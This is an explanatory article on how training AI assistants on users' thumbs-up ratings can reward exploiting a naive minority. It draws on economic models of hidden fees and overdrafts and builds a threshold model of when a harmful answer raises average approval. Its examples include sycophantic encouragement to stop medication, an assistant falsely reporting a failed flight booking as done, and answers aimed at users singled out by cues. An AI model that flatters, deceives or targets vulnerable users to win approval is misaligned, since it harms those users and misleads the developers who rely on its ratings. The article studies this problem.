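# When Training an AI Assistant on Average User Approval Rewards Exploiting a Naive Minority

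## How assistants learn from approval, and what it means to be naive

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on signs that users approve of the answers. The most familiar is the thumbs-up button beneath a reply. Suppose a user who takes medication for depression dislikes the side effects and asks an assistant whether it would be all right to stop. The assistant answers that the user knows their own body best and that stopping is a brave choice. The user is relieved and presses thumbs up. Six weeks later the depression is back. The developer's records still mark the answer as good, and if the developer trains on it, the next version of the assistant becomes slightly more likely to encourage the next person who asks. This example is invented, but according to tianpan.co's *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (2026), a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI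 withdrew in April 2025 did endorse stopping medication.

Other users would mark that answer down because they want to hear about the risk of relapse before they decide. A developer who trains for average approval, meaning the mean of users' ratings over all rated conversations, combines the ratings of both groups. Whether this training protects the first user depends on each group's size and ratings, and on whether the assistant can tell the two kinds of user apart. Economists have studied a similar problem for about two decades, in which firms in competitive markets earn their money from customers who misjudge what a purchase will cost them.

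### From ratings to training

An assistant begins as a base model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages for ChatGPT. Engineers fine-tune the base model on a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them.

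No team of people could score every answer that a model writes during training. Developers therefore usually fit a reward model, a second model that learns from a sample of human judgments and then scores answers in people's place. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the canonical form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the version that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) links scores to choices:

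P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. If 70 of 100 people prefer answer A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 0.85. If 90 prefer it, the gap is about 2.2. The scores reflect how the crowd divided, but not why the minority dissented or whether the majority would pick the same answer again a month later.

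Thumbs and emoji reactions each rate a single answer instead of comparing two, so developers handle them differently. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a given reply. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the team built a training set of a million examples in which a tenth of the replies had hearts. Developers can also train an assistant without a reward model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained assistants on simulated users' ratings with KTO, a method that adjusts the assistant directly on conversations labelled good or bad.

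If training chased the score without limit, the assistant could drift into strange text that happens to score well, because a reward model's estimates get worse for answers unlike any that people judged. Developers therefore hold the assistant near its starting point. Shapira and colleagues write the usual goal as

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence grows as the assistant's answers become less like the starting model's. The number β sets the optimization pressure. When β is small, the penalty for even a modest change in behaviour outweighs the gain in score, so the assistant stays close to the starting model. As β grows, the penalty shrinks and the assistant moves further towards whatever scores well.

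### Users and paid annotators

Paid annotators and users both supply the judgments. Annotators follow written guidelines, and they either read conversations that are mostly not their own or hold test conversations. Users rate answers to their own questions when they feel like it, by whatever standard they like, and unlike annotators, they live with the results of the assistant's advice.

Developers have good reasons to train assistants on user feedback. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' priorities often differ from those of the people who use the product, so that training on annotators' feedback alone optimizes for the researchers' idea of a good answer. Williams and colleagues add commercial reasons: user feedback costs the developer nothing, satisfied users come back, and feedback from individuals helps to personalise the assistant.

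But users reward different things. In the Meta data, hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the warm close of a conversation. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing was right. The fitted reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of an assistant. All three gave annotator-based scores the same weights (0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety), but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent at 0.3. The helpfulness score fell by 4 and 16 percent, so the version users liked best scored lowest by the annotators' standard. Some of that fall comes from spreading a fixed amount of training over more goals, and the team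 found that hearts and helpfulness generally go together.

Using annotators doesn't guarantee good advice either. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with annotators ranking replies by how engaging they were. Shapira and colleagues show that if annotators tend to favour answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model will learn to favour them too. But annotators don't have a personal wish to come off the medication, as the user in the opening case does, so that user is a problem for training mainly when users' own ratings enter the reward.

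### What developers disclose about user feedback

At least some companies train their assistants on user ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it teaches its models partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A few days later, it said that the update it had just withdrawn had included an additional reward signal based on this feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called including thumbs-up data at all "risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

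The policy has not become narrower since. OpenAI tells users on its 2026 help page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, that rating a reply allows it to train on the entire conversation, even if they have opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has similar terms for Claude. When a user gives a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. The company separates the feedback from the user's identity and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This is good for privacy, but it also means that if the user in the opening case came back six weeks later and described the relapse, nothing would connect it to the earlier thumbs up.

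Both companies reserve the right to train on ratings but do not disclose how much weight they give them, so outsiders cannot tell how much ratings shape ChatGPT's or Claude's behaviour. Meta's researchers have published more, and their methods vary. Han's team included hearts directly in the reward. Nie and colleagues found user signals too noisy for that and relied mainly on annotators. They predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue chatting within ten minutes, but used these predictions only to select training examples. They call reinforcement learning on such signals an open research question.

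Cursor, which makes a code editor, goes furthest in training on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that turns users' reactions to the company's coding model into reward signals and can release a new version every five hours. An earlier Cursor system, which handled more than 400 million requests a day, learned from which suggestions programmers accepted or rejected. Cursor called this approach unusual and wrote that most other providers used fixed datasets or paid labelers.

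### Naive and sophisticated users

Economists call consumers naive when they make systematic mistakes about the value they will get from a product, as Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018) do in their survey *Behavioral Industrial Organization*. In most models, consumers overlook part of what they will pay. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that overrating a product's quality has much the same effect on a market. People rarely pay for an assistant by the answer, so the mistake that applies to ratings is misjudging quality.

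*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) draws the sharpest contrast between naive and sophisticated consumers. Its naive consumers, called myopic, think about the price of ink only if they see it when they choose a printer. Sophisticated consumers always think about it, and if the manufacturer hides the price, they infer that it is probably high. Similarly, if an assistant gives a cheerful answer about stopping medication that leaves out the risk of relapse, a sophisticated user takes the omission as a reason to doubt the answer. The economists' models assume that naive consumers draw no such conclusions from what firms offer them. Heidhues and Kőszegi concede that there is little direct evidence for this assumption, but they find it highly plausible because people who misunderstand a product are unlikely to work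 out the seller's strategy.

When rating answers, a naive user scores some of them higher than they would if they understood the consequences, while a sophisticated user foresees the consequences and rates accordingly. An exploitative answer raises a naive user's approval but leaves that user worse off than an honest answer would. Flattery that cheers someone up without harming them is not exploitative, and neither is bad advice that the user dislikes. Someone who knows the risk of relapse, decides to stop anyway and enjoys the encouragement is not naive, even if the decision looks unwise to others. A prankster who deliberately rewards harmful answers is not naive either, although Williams and colleagues rightly count such people among the reasons feedback misleads.

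Whether someone is naive in this sense depends on both the person and the situation, and has little to do with intelligence. An engineer who immediately spots empty praise in a code review may accept it without question when the subject is an argument with a spouse. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the printer, although the ink costs about ten times as much as the printer over its life. In a British survey they also cite, half of the respondents had no idea what their own bank charged for common services.

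One common source of naivety is the wish for validation. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reports experiments by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford with 2,405 people. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make up. In one exploratory measure, 50 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent without the flattery. Yet they trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Willingness to apologise is only a rough measure of how well someone's life goes, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. But the effect appeared across ordinary participants, which suggests that the naive may not be a small minority on questions of personal conflict.

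Users can also misjudge an answer because they rate it too early. A user presses the button seconds after reading the answer, but the consequences of stopping a treatment take weeks to appear. *RLHS* (2025) models this by letting evaluators see N steps of what happens after an answer before they judge it. The error in their estimate of how much better one assistant is than another shrinks exponentially as N grows. Ordinary RLHF is the case N = 0. The result assumes that evaluators judge correctly whatever they have seen, apart from random slips, so it covers errors from judging early but not errors from wanting validation.

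Users can also fail to see what the assistant did. If an assistant gets an error message when it tries to book a flight, it can still report that the booking went through, and the user, who sees only the report, has every reason to be pleased. Williams and colleagues observe that this inability to see what happened affects all users equally, whereas in therapy-like conversations many people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. How many users are naive therefore depends on the task as much as on the population.

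### Approval, welfare and their averages

A rating records a user's approval, not their welfare, which is how well things go for them as a result of the answer. Developers can collect millions of ratings but hardly ever observe welfare. According to tianpan.co, the thumbs-down button measures "the conjunction of quality and palatability", so a correct answer can get a thumbs-down because the user dislikes it.

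Approval is still informative. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts in a new user's ratings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. But returning is itself a form of approval, and people return to things that are bad for them. Approval tracks benefit most closely where users can check the result. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users trying to get work done are hard to fool, and their measures include whether the model's edits survive in the user's code. Users can't check a decision to stop medication in that way within the hour.

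Averaging can also hide harm to a few users. An update might give 990 of 1,000 users slightly clearer explanations but encourage the other ten to abandon a treatment they need. If all 1,000 like their answers a little better, average approval rises. Average welfare may rise or fall, depending on how the 990 small gains compare with ten relapses, but the ten are worse off either way.

The average also includes only rated conversations, and most conversations are never rated. If one user in a hundred is naive but naive users rate conversations five times as often as everyone else, they supply almost 5 percent of the ratings.

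## How firms profit from naive consumers

A small group of customers who misjudge a product can supply much of its revenue, just as a few naive users can supply an outsized share of the ratings. Economists have explained why competing firms often have no reason to win these customers over by telling them what they really pay and offering them a better deal. *Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi, 2014) reviews part of this work under the name exploitative contracting, the study of contracts that firms design mainly to take advantage of customers' mistakes.

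### Hidden add-ons

Gabaix and Laibson model a market in which each firm sells a base good and an add-on. For a hotel, these might be the room and parking, and for a bank, the account and the fee for letting the balance fall below a minimum. Each firm sets both prices and decides whether to advertise the add-on's price at no cost or hide it, which economists call shrouding. Consumers then choose a firm, and those who haven't seen the add-on's price learn it only afterwards.

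A firm can charge at most p̄ for the add-on. If it charged more, customers would leave, complain or find a last-minute way around the charge, or a regulator would step in. Sophisticated buyers can avoid the add-on by planning ahead, at a cost e that is less than p̄. A hotel guest, for example, might take taxis instead of renting a car that needs parking. Sophisticated buyers assume that a hidden price equals p̄, and they are right, because a firm that hides the price gains nothing by charging less. Naive buyers compare only the base prices and end up paying for the add-on.

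Let n be the share of buyers who are naive. (Gabaix and Laibson's own symbol for this share is α, so their sophisticated share is 1 − α.) To keep the sums simple, suppose that the add-on costs the firm nothing to supply. The firm then has two ways to earn money from it:

- It can advertise the add-on at a price of e. Sophisticated buyers are just willing to pay that much, so everyone buys and the firm earns e per customer.
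- It can hide the price and charge p̄. Only naive buyers pay, so the firm earns n × p̄ per customer on average.

Hiding the price earns more when n × p̄ is greater than e, which gives the condition for shrouding:

n > e / p̄

In a fully competitive market, firms can't keep this money. Each one cuts its base price to win customers from the others until no profit remains, which leaves the base price at cost − n × p̄.

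Suppose the cap on the add-on price is 20, avoiding the add-on costs 5, and half the buyers are naive. The naive share is above the threshold of 5/20, or 25 percent, so firms hide the price. The add-on brings in 10 per customer on average, and competition pushes the base price to 10 below cost. Naive buyers save 10 on the base good and pay 20 for the add-on, so in total they pay 10 above cost. Sophisticated buyers save the same 10 and spend 5 on avoiding the add-on, so their total spending is 5 below cost.

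The naive buyers' overpayment funds the sophisticated buyers' discount, so the discount is a cross-subsidy. Of the 10 that each naive buyer overpays, a sophisticated buyer keeps 5, and the other 5 is wasted on avoiding an add-on that would have cost nothing to supply.

The next table varies the naive share and keeps the cap and the avoidance cost the same. All amounts are relative to the cost of supply.

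| Naive share | Base price | Naive buyer's total | Sophisticated buyer's total, with avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −18 | +2 | −13 |
| 50% | −10 | +10 | −5 |
| 30% | −6 | +14 | −1 |
| 10% | −5 | 0 | 0 |

As naive buyers become rarer, each loses more because the discount on the base good shrinks. The exploitation stops when fewer than 25 percent of buyers are naive. If 10 percent are naive, for example, firms advertise the add-on at 5, everyone buys it, and nobody pays more than cost.

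A small naive minority isn't always safe, however, because the threshold depends on how easily everyone else can avoid the add-on. If avoiding it cost 0.10 instead of 5, firms would hide the price once just over half a percent of customers were naive. With 1 percent naive, the base price would be 0.20 below cost. The sophisticated 99 percent would have no reason to complain, since each would come out 0.10 ahead, but each naive buyer would pay 19.80 above cost.

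Under competition, naive buyers lose money because they share a market with sophisticated buyers. Sarver (2024), in *Shrouded Attributes*, lecture slides for a Duke University course, shows this with a hotel room that costs 100 to supply. Guests value it at 120, and the hotel can charge up to 20 for extras they hadn't thought about. If all guests are naive and the hotel has no competitors, it charges 120 for the room and 20 for the extras, so guests pay 140 for a stay worth 120 to them. If a second hotel opens, the room price falls to 80 and guests pay 100 in total, which is what the room costs to supply. Their mistake no longer costs them anything. They start to lose again when sophisticated guests arrive, take the cheap room and skip the extras, because competition returns the hotels' profit on extras through the base price, which is the same for everyone.

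### The curse of debiasing

Suppose an honest rival enters the market in which half the buyers are naive. It sells the base good at cost, gives away the add-on and runs advertisements that explain the hidden charge. Sophisticated buyers stay with their current sellers because they already pay 5 below cost. Naive buyers who miss the advertisements also stay, because they see only that the rival's base price is 10 higher than everyone else's.

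The remaining naive buyers understand the advertisements, and learn both that they have been overpaying and how to stop. They can keep buying the base good from their old firm at 10 below cost, spend 5 on avoiding the add-on, and end up 5 better off than with the honest rival. The rival has made each of them 15 better off and cost its competitors 20 per buyer in add-on sales, but has gained no customers. To win them, it would have to offer both goods for a total of 5 below cost and lose 5 on every sale. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Teaching profitable customers about the charge makes them unprofitable, so neither the honest firm nor its competitors gain by doing it.

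This was a reply to a common view among economists. Carl Shapiro had argued in 1995 that manufacturers would compete away inefficient charges for spare parts and supplies by advertising a lower total cost of ownership. In the model, Shapiro's argument holds when the naive share is below the threshold, and Sarver works through such a case. If firms in the market with 10 percent naive buyers hid the add-on price, the base price would be 2 below cost, and avoiding the add-on would bring sophisticated buyers' total to 3 above cost. A rival could openly charge 2 below cost for the base good and 4 for the add-on. Sophisticated buyers would save 1 by switching, and the rival would make a profit of 2 on each of them.

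Above the threshold, the honest rival attracts no naive buyers, even if advertising is free and all of them read and understand it. Yet the same market might stay honest if it started that way. If all the other firms already advertise their add-on prices, and more than half of the naive buyers take notice, fewer than 25 percent of all buyers remain naive. A firm that raised its add-on price to 20 would then lose more sales than it gained. So the market can settle into either state, and no single firm can profitably move it to the other.

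Firms would like to get rid of sophisticated customers, but they can't drive them away without also losing naive ones unless they can tell the two apart. Naive buyers have little reason to object to the arrangement. Sarver points out that nobody believes they are naive, so everyone expects to benefit from the cross-subsidy.

The theory depends on firms deliberately hiding information, and Gabaix and Laibson give examples. Hewlett-Packard's website put the cost of printing more clicks from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer. Chase offered a credit card that charged no interest on balances moved from other cards, but the small print let the bank put repayments towards that interest-free balance first, while interest built up on new purchases. Sophisticated customers could avoid this by moving a debt to the card and never buying anything with it, but customers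 who used it for shopping could pay interest they hadn't expected. Gabaix and Laibson also cite an experiment by James Choi and colleagues in which business students avoided investment funds with high fees only when a separate statement spelled out the fees.

These examples fit the model but don't test its threshold. To test it, Gabaix and Laibson proposed estimating the ratio n × p̄ / e in different markets and checking whether firms hide charges more where the ratio is higher. They also acknowledge that the model omits two effects. Consumers eventually learn about some charges, although new customers arrive and firms invent new charges. Some buyers would also leave the market if they knew the full cost, which gives firms another reason to hide it.

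### Contracts built on mispredicted behaviour

Some consumers read every price correctly but misjudge what they will pay because they misjudge how they will behave. In *Contract Design and Self-Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) study people who favor the present over the future more than they expect to. A gym visit takes effort now and brings benefits later, so these people go less often than they planned. Buying on credit is pleasant now and costs money later, so they do it more than they planned. DellaVigna and Malmendier show that the most profitable contracts price gym visits below the gym's cost of providing them and loans above the lender's cost.

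Suppose a new gym member expects to visit ten times a month but will go only four times. If the gym cuts the price of a visit by $1, the member expects to save $10 and will accept a monthly fee that is $10 higher. The gym gives up only $4 in visit charges, so it gains $6. It can keep doing this until visits are free. A credit card issuer profits by raising the charge for use instead. A cardholder who expects to owe $100 through the year but will owe $1,000 expects an extra percentage point of interest to cost $1. The bank collects $10 and can easily afford a welcome gift that makes up for the expected $1.

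DellaVigna and Malmendier also find that firms charge fees late in the contract and make it harder to switch, because customers underestimate how likely they are to renew. But such contracts don't prove that customers are naive. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, note that DellaVigna and Malmendier's model predicts the same direction of pricing for sophisticated customers. People who know they'll be tempted to skip the gym may want free visits to encourage themselves to go, so a membership that makes money from customers who don't keep their resolutions can also help others keep theirs.

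The mistake doesn't have to be large either. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models competing lenders whose borrowers overestimate their own self-control. Each contract offers a cheap plan for those who repay early and a large penalty for those who don't. In a simplified version, a borrower can repay 100 this month or 115 next month. The borrower expects to count next month's cost at 90 percent of its value when the bill arrives, but will actually count it at only 85 percent. Since 90 percent of 115 is 103.5, which is more than 100, the borrower expects to pay on time. But 85 percent of 115 is 97.75, which is less than 100, so when the bill arrives the borrower puts it off and pays the extra 15.

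Suppose the borrower is almost right and will count next month's cost at 89.9 percent. The lender can lower the penalty to 11.2, and the borrower still expects to pay on time and still doesn't. The error has shrunk from five percentage points to a tenth of one, but the penalty has fallen only from 15 to 11.2. The lender chooses the point at which people switch from one plan to the other, and can place it inside even a narrow gap between what they expect to do and what they do. Heidhues and Kőszegi find the same jump in their full model, where even very slightly naive borrowers do much worse than those who are not naive at all. Slightly naive borrowers also borrow too much, because they think credit is cheaper than it will be for them. In the model, borrowers are harmed by overestimating their self-control but not by underestimating it.

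Lenders in this model don't need to know who is naive, because borrowers with the same expectations about themselves sign the same contract. Only those whose expectations are correct repay early and avoid the penalty. Heidhues and Kőszegi see the same pattern in many American credit cards of the time. Customers who paid the whole bill within the month owed no interest on their purchases, but those who left even $1 unpaid owed interest on all of them.

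### Menus that sort customers

In the models so far, naive and sophisticated customers can buy the same thing. A firm can also offer two deals and let customers sort themselves. Eliaz and Spiegler give the example of a casino whose guests arrive wanting to play a slot machine once, for which they would pay at most $6. After one game, though, they will want to go on, and will pay up to $5 for each of ten more. Half-price entry would attract everyone, but the casino can do better with these two offers:

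- Pay $6 for each game.
- Play the first game free, and pay $49.99 for ten more.

Fully naive guests are sure they'll stop after one game, so they take the second offer to save $6. After the first game, they want to continue and pay the $49.99. Fully sophisticated guests know this would happen to them. They choose the first offer because, at $6 a game, they won't be tempted to play again. The casino earns as much as it could from each group without knowing who belongs to which.

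Eliaz and Spiegler describe the second offer as a kind of bet. The guest bets on stopping after one game, the casino bets against it, and each side thinks it has the better deal. Naive guests accept because of the one game they expect to play, and the casino makes its money from the ten they didn't expect to play. In the general model, people differ in how likely they think it is that their tastes won't change. Fairly realistic people all choose the same contract, which protects them from their later selves. More naive people choose exploitative contracts, and the firm's profit from a customer rises with that customer's naivety.

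This model has a single seller, so sophisticated guests get no discount from the naive guests' losses and pay $6, the most the game was worth to them. But the naive guests' presence doesn't hurt the sophisticated guests either, and the casino has no reason to turn anyone away. A cross-subsidy appears when firms compete for both groups with the same low price.

An assistant could sort its users in a similar way if it let them choose between frank criticism and encouragement. Users who want encouragement and know how it affects them lose nothing. But a user who picks encouragement believing it won't sway their judgement makes the same sort of mistake as the guest who takes the free game.

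### Who pays overdraft fees

Overdrafts are one of the best-documented cases in which a few customers provide most of the revenue. British bank accounts are often free as long as the customer doesn't go into debt, which makes the account a cheap base good and the overdraft an expensive add-on. An overdraft is unarranged if the customer hasn't agreed it with the bank in advance or has gone over the agreed limit. The *High-Cost Credit Review* (2018) by the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, found that 1.5 percent of customers paid more than half of all unarranged overdraft fees in 2016. Over a year, banks took in about £2.50 for every pound lent this way, compared with 25p for arranged overdrafts. The regulator found that differences in the banks' costs didn't justify the gap.

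American figures are similar. Low, Nagypál and colleagues (2017), in *Data Point*, studied accounts at several large banks for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator. They counted how often each account went overdrawn or had a payment refused for lack of money in the year to June 2012. Accounts with more than 10 such events made up 9 percent of all accounts and paid 79 percent of the fees. Those with more than 20 made up about 5 percent and paid over 63 percent.

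The 14 percent of British customers who used an overdraft every month paid 69 percent of all overdraft charges. That share alone doesn't show that they were naive, because they also did 81 percent of the borrowing. Paying a charge that is easy to avoid is better evidence of naivety. The FCA found that customers could have avoided over a fifth of unarranged overdrafts by using their own cash or savings, and half if they had also used spare credit on arranged overdrafts and cards from the same bank. Only about 20 percent of people readily understood how prices differed and could pick out the best deal.

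American banks may charge overdraft fees on one-off card payments and cash withdrawals only if the customer has agreed to this in advance. Low and colleagues compared frequent overdrafters who had agreed with those who hadn't, and found the two groups alike in many other ways. The typical customer who had agreed went overdrawn only four more times a year than the typical customer who hadn't, but paid 13 more fees. Because customers chose their own group, the difference doesn't measure exactly what any one of them would save by withdrawing consent. The bank is also likely to decline a card payment if a customer who has withdrawn consent is short of money. Still, many customers seem to pay a lot for a service they could turn off.

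Many frequent overdrafters expect to overdraw. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Overdraft Fee Report Slams ‘Surprises,’ but Data Shows Usefulness*, more than half of respondents in households that had paid over ten fees in a year expected their most recent overdraft. In the same survey, the CFPB found that 51 percent of these households still had credit available on a card. Some people probably chose the overdraft because it was quick, and others may not have thought of the card. Customers who expect this week's overdraft also may not have foreseen a year of fees when they chose the bank, which is the choice that the hidden add-on model describes. Many also have few alternatives. Low and colleagues found that frequent overdrafters tend to have lower credit scores than other customers and are less likely to have a credit card. The revenue comes from a mixture of misjudgement, convenience and need,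 and the surveys don't show how much comes from each.

The CFPB (2023) reports that seven of the 20 American banks with the most revenue from these fees in 2021 reduced or eliminated overdraft fees that year or the next. American banks and credit unions still collected over $12 billion from the fees in 2025, according to *Overdraft Fees Rising In Absence of CFPB Rule* (2026), a brief from NCLC, a consumer advocacy group.

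Britain offers a partial test of the cross-subsidy. Since April 2020, its banks can no longer charge fixed fees for overdraft borrowing or higher prices for unarranged overdrafts than for arranged ones. If the old fees had subsidized other customers' overdrafts, those customers should have paid more once the fees ended. The regulator, the FCA, expected this, and its main forecast was that charges would fall for the 30 percent of people in the most deprived areas and rise for the other 70 percent. The FCA's *Evaluation Paper 23/1* (2023) found that the effect on the poorest tenth matched this forecast. The result for everyone else was closer to a more optimistic forecast, in which interest rates settled at a lower level. Retail Banker International's *FCA overdraft regulations help UK consumers save almost £1bn* reports the regulator's estimate that people in the most deprived areas saved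 £153 million in 2021, compared with its forecast of £101 million a year.

So better-off customers seem to have lost less than a full cross-subsidy would imply. One likely reason is weak competition, which would have let banks keep part of the fees as profit. The six largest providers had about 90 percent of the market, and overdraft users rarely switched. But the evaluation measured overdraft charges and borrowing, so it would have missed any money banks recovered elsewhere, for example by paying less interest on savings.

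## When exploiting a minority raises average approval

Banks profit from customers who misjudge their overdrafts. When a developer trains an assistant on users' ratings, approval takes the place of profit, and training rewards a harmful answer if it raises the average rating. Whether it does depends on how many users are naive, how much they like the answer, and how much everyone else dislikes it. The small model below is original to this reference and uses those quantities to determine when a harmful answer raises average approval.

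### One answer for everyone

Suppose an assistant can answer a certain kind of question either honestly or exploitatively. When people ask about stopping medication, for example, it can explain the risk of relapse or simply encourage them. Let approval be the share of users who press thumbs up, and assume for now that everyone rates. Of the people who ask, a share n are naive and the rest are sophisticated. Compared with the honest answer, the exploitative one gains g in approval among naive users and loses ℓ among sophisticated users. If everyone gets it, average approval changes by

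n × g − (1 − n) × ℓ

This is above zero when

n > ℓ / (g + ℓ)

As an invented example, suppose 40 percent of naive users would approve of the honest answer and 90 percent of the exploitative one, so g is 0.5. Among sophisticated users, approval drops from 80 to 70 percent, so ℓ is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent. If only 2 percent of users are naive, exploiting everyone changes average approval by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.1 = −0.088, or almost nine fewer thumbs up per hundred users. Training for average approval then favours giving everyone the honest answer, even though naive users like it less, because exploitation would lose more approval from sophisticated users than it would gain from naive ones.

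This protection depends on how much sophisticated users dislike the exploitative answer. If the answer is subtle enough that only one sophisticated user in a hundred withdraws a thumbs up, ℓ falls to 0.01 and the threshold drops to just under 2 percent. Exploiting everyone would then slightly raise average approval.

Naivety depends on the subject, so each kind of question has its own n. If a fifth of the people who ask about a quarrel with their spouse want validation more than they realise, n is 20 percent for those questions. With g and ℓ as before, flattering everyone who asks such a question would raise average approval by 0.02.

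### Answers that depend on a cue

An assistant doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Its replies depend on the text of the conversation, and anything in that text that is more common among naive users can serve as a cue. A request for reassurance might be one. If only users who show the cue get the exploitative answer, the test stays the same, except that the share of naive users among those who show the cue replaces n:

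P(naive | cue) > ℓ / (g + ℓ)

If the cue is perfect, everyone who shows it is naive, so the left side is 1. Exploitation then raises average approval for any n above zero. In the example, the increase is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Sophisticated users see only honest answers, so they no longer give the low ratings that would have protected naive users.

Real cues make mistakes. Suppose a share a of naive users and a share b of other users show the cue. Exploiting those who show it raises the average when

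a / b > ((1 − n) × ℓ) / (n × g)

If 2 percent of users are naive, the right side is 0.098/0.01, so the cue must be at least 9.8 times as common among naive users as among the rest. A cue that 60 percent of naive users and 3 percent of other users show is 20 times as common among naive users. The next table shows this example for 10,000 users.

| | Naive | Not naive |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 | 9,800 |
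| Show the cue and get the exploitative answer | 120 | 294 |
| Change in thumbs up | +60 | −29 |

Average approval rises by about 0.003, or 31 thumbs up per 10,000 users, even though 294 of the 414 people who get the exploitative answer (about 71 percent) are not naive. It rises because the other 29 percent are naive, which is well above the threshold of 17 percent. So using a cue can raise average approval even when most of the people it selects are not naive, as long as the naive ones like the answer much more than the others dislike it.

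As naive users become rarer, the cue has to be sharper and there is less to gain:

| Naive share | Change if everyone is exploited | Change with a perfect cue | How many times as common the cue must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.020 | +0.100 | no cue needed |
| 10% | −0.040 | +0.050 | 1.8 |
| 2% | −0.088 | +0.010 | 9.8 |
| 0.33% | −0.098 | +0.002 | 60 |

The last row uses a figure from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as several life crises at once, in about one in 300. Vulnerable and naive people overlap only partly, so this is only a guide to how rare a naive minority might be. Several weaker cues can together match a single cue that is 60 times as common among naive users as among other users. For example, two cues that are each eight times as common among naive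 users are together 64 times as common, provided that they occur independently within each group. A long conversation can contain many cues.

The model identifies which answers would raise average approval, but it doesn't predict whether training will produce them. A gain of 0.002 may be too small to affect what the assistant learns, depending partly on the optimization pressure.

### When naive users rate more often

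Users rarely rate an assistant's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a chat tool for programmers whose users gave a thumbs up or down in about 2 percent of conversations. Users of a scientific research assistant rated fewer than 2 percent of its reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), and those who did were self-selected. With so few ratings, a difference in rating habits between two groups can change whose opinions the average reflects.

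Suppose naive users rate one conversation in 11 and everyone else rates one in 54. The overall rate is still 2 percent, but naive users now rate five times as often. They make up 2 percent of users and supply about 9 percent of the ratings. In general, if naive users rate w times as often as others, their share of the ratings is

w × n / (w × n + 1 − n)

This share takes the place of n in the test. At 9 percent it is below the 17 percent threshold, so exploiting everyone still lowers the average. But exploiting only where a cue appears now raises the average if the cue is about twice as common among naive users as among others, instead of 9.8 times as common. With the cue from the earlier example, the average over rated conversations would rise by about 0.025, eight times as much as before. If naive users rated ten times as often as others, exploiting everyone would raise the average even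 without a cue.

It isn't clear that naive users rate more often. People tend to rate when they feel strongly. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), a study of assistants that guide people through manual tasks, ratings on a five-point scale clustered at 1 and 5. Someone who has just heard what they badly wanted to hear may be more likely to leave a rating than someone who got a decent answer about a spreadsheet. But a sophisticated user who spots a dangerous omission may also feel strongly enough to rate.

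The threshold shifts only if naive and sophisticated users who are equally satisfied differ in how often they rate. A general tendency for unhappy users to rate more doesn't shift it. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, whether they are naive or sophisticated, every version of the assistant looks worse than it is, but the version that most users approve of still ranks first.

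The mix of people who rate Claude's responses may be changing. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Over that year, the share in which the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions grew, and signs of vulnerability became more common. One explanation they offer is that the people giving feedback increasingly include vulnerable users, because as assistants make fewer plain errors, fewer people rate because of errors, and emotionally charged conversations make up more of the ratings. But they couldn't separate this from other explanations, such as users becoming more willing to confide in an assistant.

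The same data bear on g. Conversations that the team flagged as moderately or severely risky in this way got thumbs up more often than the average conversation. This is consistent with some users liking answers that are bad for them, but it doesn't measure g, because it compares different conversations rather than two possible answers to the same user.

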